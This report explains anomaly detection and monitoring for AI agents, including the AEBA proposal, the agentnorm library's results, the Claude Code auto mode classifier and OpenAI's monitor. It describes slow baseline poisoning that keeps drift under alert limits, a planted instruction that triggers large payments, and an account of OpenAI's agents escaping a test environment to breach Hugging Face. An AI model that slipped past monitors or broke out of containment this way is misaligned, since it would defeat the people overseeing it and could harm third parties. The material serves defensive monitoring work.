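Google also sells a detector for known threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, it checks for connections to known malicious addresses and for reverse shells, which give an attacker remote control of a computer. An operator can therefore use rules for known attacks and anomaly detection for others.

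### The AEBA proposal

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for this kind of monitoring. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif submitted the first version in April 2026 and renewed it on 26 August with little apparent change. The current version expires on 27 February 2027. The IETF's status page for the first version listed no publication stream or intended status, so AEBA is one person's proposal and not a standard.

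Under the proposal, each agent has a short-term baseline covering the latest 24 hours and a long-term one covering 90 days. Both record measures such as event rate, number of distinct tools and cost per task. The monitor compares the agent with these baselines and with a peer group of agents that do similar work. It then combines the comparisons, using weights the implementer chooses, into a deviation score from 0 to 1 for each event.

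A score of 1 means the deviation is at least as large as the largest seen during the baseline period, so the score can't separate a more extreme new attack from the oddest benign event. Isolation forests have a similar limitation with values outside their training range.

Rules run alongside the scores to detect patterns such as a sudden rise in payments or a failed identity check. In Sharif's invented example, a shopping agent normally handles eight events a minute, and 40% of them are payments, typically of about $40. A planted instruction then makes it attempt 15 payments of $5,000 to a new recipient in 30 seconds, through a payment system it normally uses only 5% of the time.

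The unusual payment system is weak evidence by itself because, at the agent's normal pace, about ten legitimate payments an hour would use it. The new recipient and the burst of payments are much stronger evidence, and the burst would break a simple rule. Sharif reports no tests of the scores or the rules on real agents.

### Baseline poisoning

The 90-day baseline is meant to counter baseline poisoning, in which an attacker changes an agent's behaviour so slowly that the detector's baseline shifts with it. Suppose an attacker writes tickets that raise the support agent's average by 0.1 calls each day. The operator compares each day's average with the previous day's and raises an alarm if it rose by more than 0.3 calls. Ignoring random variation, the alarm never sounds, and after 90 days the average has grown from 6 calls to 15.

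If the operator instead compares each day with the average of the past 90 days, the gap passes 0.3 calls on the fourth day. Sharif proposes a similar check, with a large difference between the two baselines as a reason for an alert.

A 90-day average also moves, so a more patient attacker can still escape. If the number of calls per day rises steadily by r each day, the latest average is about 45r above the 90-day average, because the data in the 90-day average is 45 days old on average. When r is 0.005, the gap is only 0.225, which is below the limit, yet after a year the agent makes about 1.8 more calls per day. A fixed reference from a period the operator trusts would reveal this rise after about 60 days. But it would also raise alarms when customers' needs change, so someone would have to investigate them and occasionally replace the reference.

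Peer groups provide another point of comparison that poisoning one agent doesn't change. They help less if the attacker sends the same tickets to every agent in the group, and not at all if the company has only one support agent. Sharif also acknowledges that AEBA can't detect malicious behaviour that has always been within the baseline.

### When an agent has no history

Long baselines are hard to keep when developers change the agent often. The developer of agentnorm says that agent versions change weekly, so a 90-day baseline could mix data from a dozen versions. Agentnorm starts a new baseline for each version, which prevents a large number of alerts after a release but discards the older data that could reveal poisoning. An operator could restart the baseline for calls per run at each release and keep a long baseline for quantities that a release shouldn't change, such as the share of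 replies sent to addresses that don't match the ticket.

The library's developer tested it on an unseen agent in a live IT-operations system, and its five checks together flagged every benign run. The developer based the library's handling of new agents on that test.

| Check | What it looks for | Benign runs flagged before the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Far more data than usual | 0% | Pool |
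| Sequence | An unusual path through the tools | 0% | Pool |
| Scope | Another customer's data | 0% | Assert |
| Novel tool | A tool the agent has never used | 100% | Pool |
| Rate | A large change in calls per run | 53.6% | Suppress |

This is the developer's own account of one deployment and tens of runs. If there were 30 runs, for example, a check that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 10%. The novel-tool result is easier to trust because its cause is obvious. A detector with no earlier data on an agent treats all of that agent's tools as new.

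The repair treats the checks in three ways:

- **Pool** means borrowing data from other agents. A simple version takes a weighted average of the new agent's runs and the population's. If five runs return 100 rows on average, the population average is 40 and the population counts as 20 runs, the estimate is (5 × 100 + 20 × 40)/25, or 52 rows.
- **Assert** means checking an entitlement that needs no history. A run for one customer may not touch another customer's data, even on an agent's first day.
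- **Suppress** means switching a check off until the agent has enough history, as the library does for calls per run.

After the repair, the checks raised no alerts on the benign runs. The documentation lists the sequence and novel-tool checks as pooled, but its example output for a new version marks both as uncalibrated, so some of the improvement may come from switching checks off.

This leaves a new version with less protection, and in simulations the library missed every burst of extra calls. A support agent with 10,000 runs a day produces the 500 runs needed for a 0.2% threshold in little more than an hour. An agent with ten runs a day needs 50 days, so with weekly releases it would never have enough. The written 20-call limit and the list of permitted tools need no history and can protect a new version in the meantime.

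Starting a new baseline also requires knowing that the agent has changed, and a provider can replace an online model without changing its name. agentnorm can test for this by sending the same prompts at two different times and comparing the style of the answers. With 20 prompts, the test distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Amazon's Nova Pro in every trial, but Nova Lite from Nova Pro in only 59% of trials. With 50 prompts, it detected all three model differences the developer tried. With only five prompts, the default form of the test can't detect any change at the 5% level. It works by swapping the old and new answers to each prompt, and five prompts give too few combinations for a p-value below 1/16.

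### Detection rates on synthetic runs

The developer also planted anomalies in 2,400 simulated runs from three agents with known histories. The checks shared a 1% false-alarm budget.

| Planted anomaly | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Three extra copies of normal calls | 98.7% |
| A tool never seen before | 100% |
| Data belonging to another customer | 100% |
| One result 100 times its usual size | 69.3% |
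| The same call ten times in a row | 100% |

These rates suggest that the library would catch LOOP and NEW TOOL once it had enough history. It did much worse on a moderate data leak: a result 30 times its usual size raised an alert in only 26.1% of runs, and in 67.1% with a 20% budget. The developer describes the figures as an upper bound against an attacker who adapts, because the runs are synthetic and include only anomalies that somebody had already thought of.

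In another test, on 4,000 benign runs and 200 generated attacks, recall was 100% at every setting the developer tried, which the developer takes as a sign that the attacks were too easy. The library did find one real fault, in which the IT-operations agent returned one customer's data during a run for another. The check that caught it enforces an entitlement, so this result supports written rules more than learned baselines.

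Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes a test of simple tool-call statistics in a conference talk abstract. It built a baseline from clean runs and used the number, order and variety of calls to detect misbehaviour across 656 runs of Claude models. Precision was 100% on well-defined tasks, but the method failed on vague ones. About 30% of the misbehaving runs looked normal until the researchers compared their outputs. The abstract doesn't give recall or the number of alerts, so the precision figure could be based on only a few detections.

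### Cheap checks before slow ones

As in the LumiMAS tests, an operator can check every run with a detector that needs little compute and use slower analysis only on the runs it flags. Anthropic measured a version of this approach in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode uses a language model instead of a statistical detector, but the same trade-off applies.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project. A language model checks the remaining actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, using a prompt that favours blocking. If the answer is to block, the model reasons about the same input before deciding.

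| Test data | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the alarms on real dangerous actions. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had approved it.

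The 0.4% false-alarm rate is per action. If errors were independent, about 2.4% of the support agent's benign six-call runs would raise a false alarm. That would be roughly 235 runs a day, which would take nearly 20 hours to check. Anthropic avoids most of this checking by returning the refusal to the agent, which can try a safer approach. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

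Some operators add further checks before the model. The payroll company Gusto sends tool traffic through a proxy that restricts tools and inspects prompts, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

A statistical detector could provide the quick check for the support agent. With 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, it would pass 575 runs a day to a language-model judge. The GPT-4o judge in the LumiMAS tests took 8.4 seconds per run. At that speed, judging the flagged runs would take about 80 minutes a day, compared with 23 hours for all runs. The detector's threshold should be fairly loose, because the judge can dismiss false alarms but doesn't receive the bad runs that the detector misses.

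The judge should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs. The detector in this example misses 20 bad runs a day, so a daily sample of 100 would include one of them about every five days. That is slow, but without the sample the operator would have no evidence about what the detector misses.

### Alert volumes and human reviewers

People are also unreliable reviewers, especially when nearly everything they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one request per session with an obviously dangerous command. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode rejected 89%. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

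Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product does better than people. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. They were approving actions, whereas an analyst reads alerts that a detector has already selected. Still, the result supports Axelsson's concern that people stop paying attention when real problems are rare.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported that its monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day. Many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

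OpenAI says the monitor caught every incident that employees had reported separately. That is weak evidence of high recall, because employees report only what they notice.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own account, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted the company on 27 June, but it missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A more sensitive detector might not have prevented the breach. Automatic containment of the kind AWS recommends is meant to address such delays, provided the alarm is reliable enough to trigger it.

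No operator appears to have published all three of these figures for a statistical detector on agents' runs: the number of alerts per day, the share that were true, and the time analysts spent on them. OpenAI's figures come from a language-model monitor and cover volume but not precision or workload. The five minutes per alert used for the support agent is therefore an assumption, which operators should replace with their own reviewers' times.
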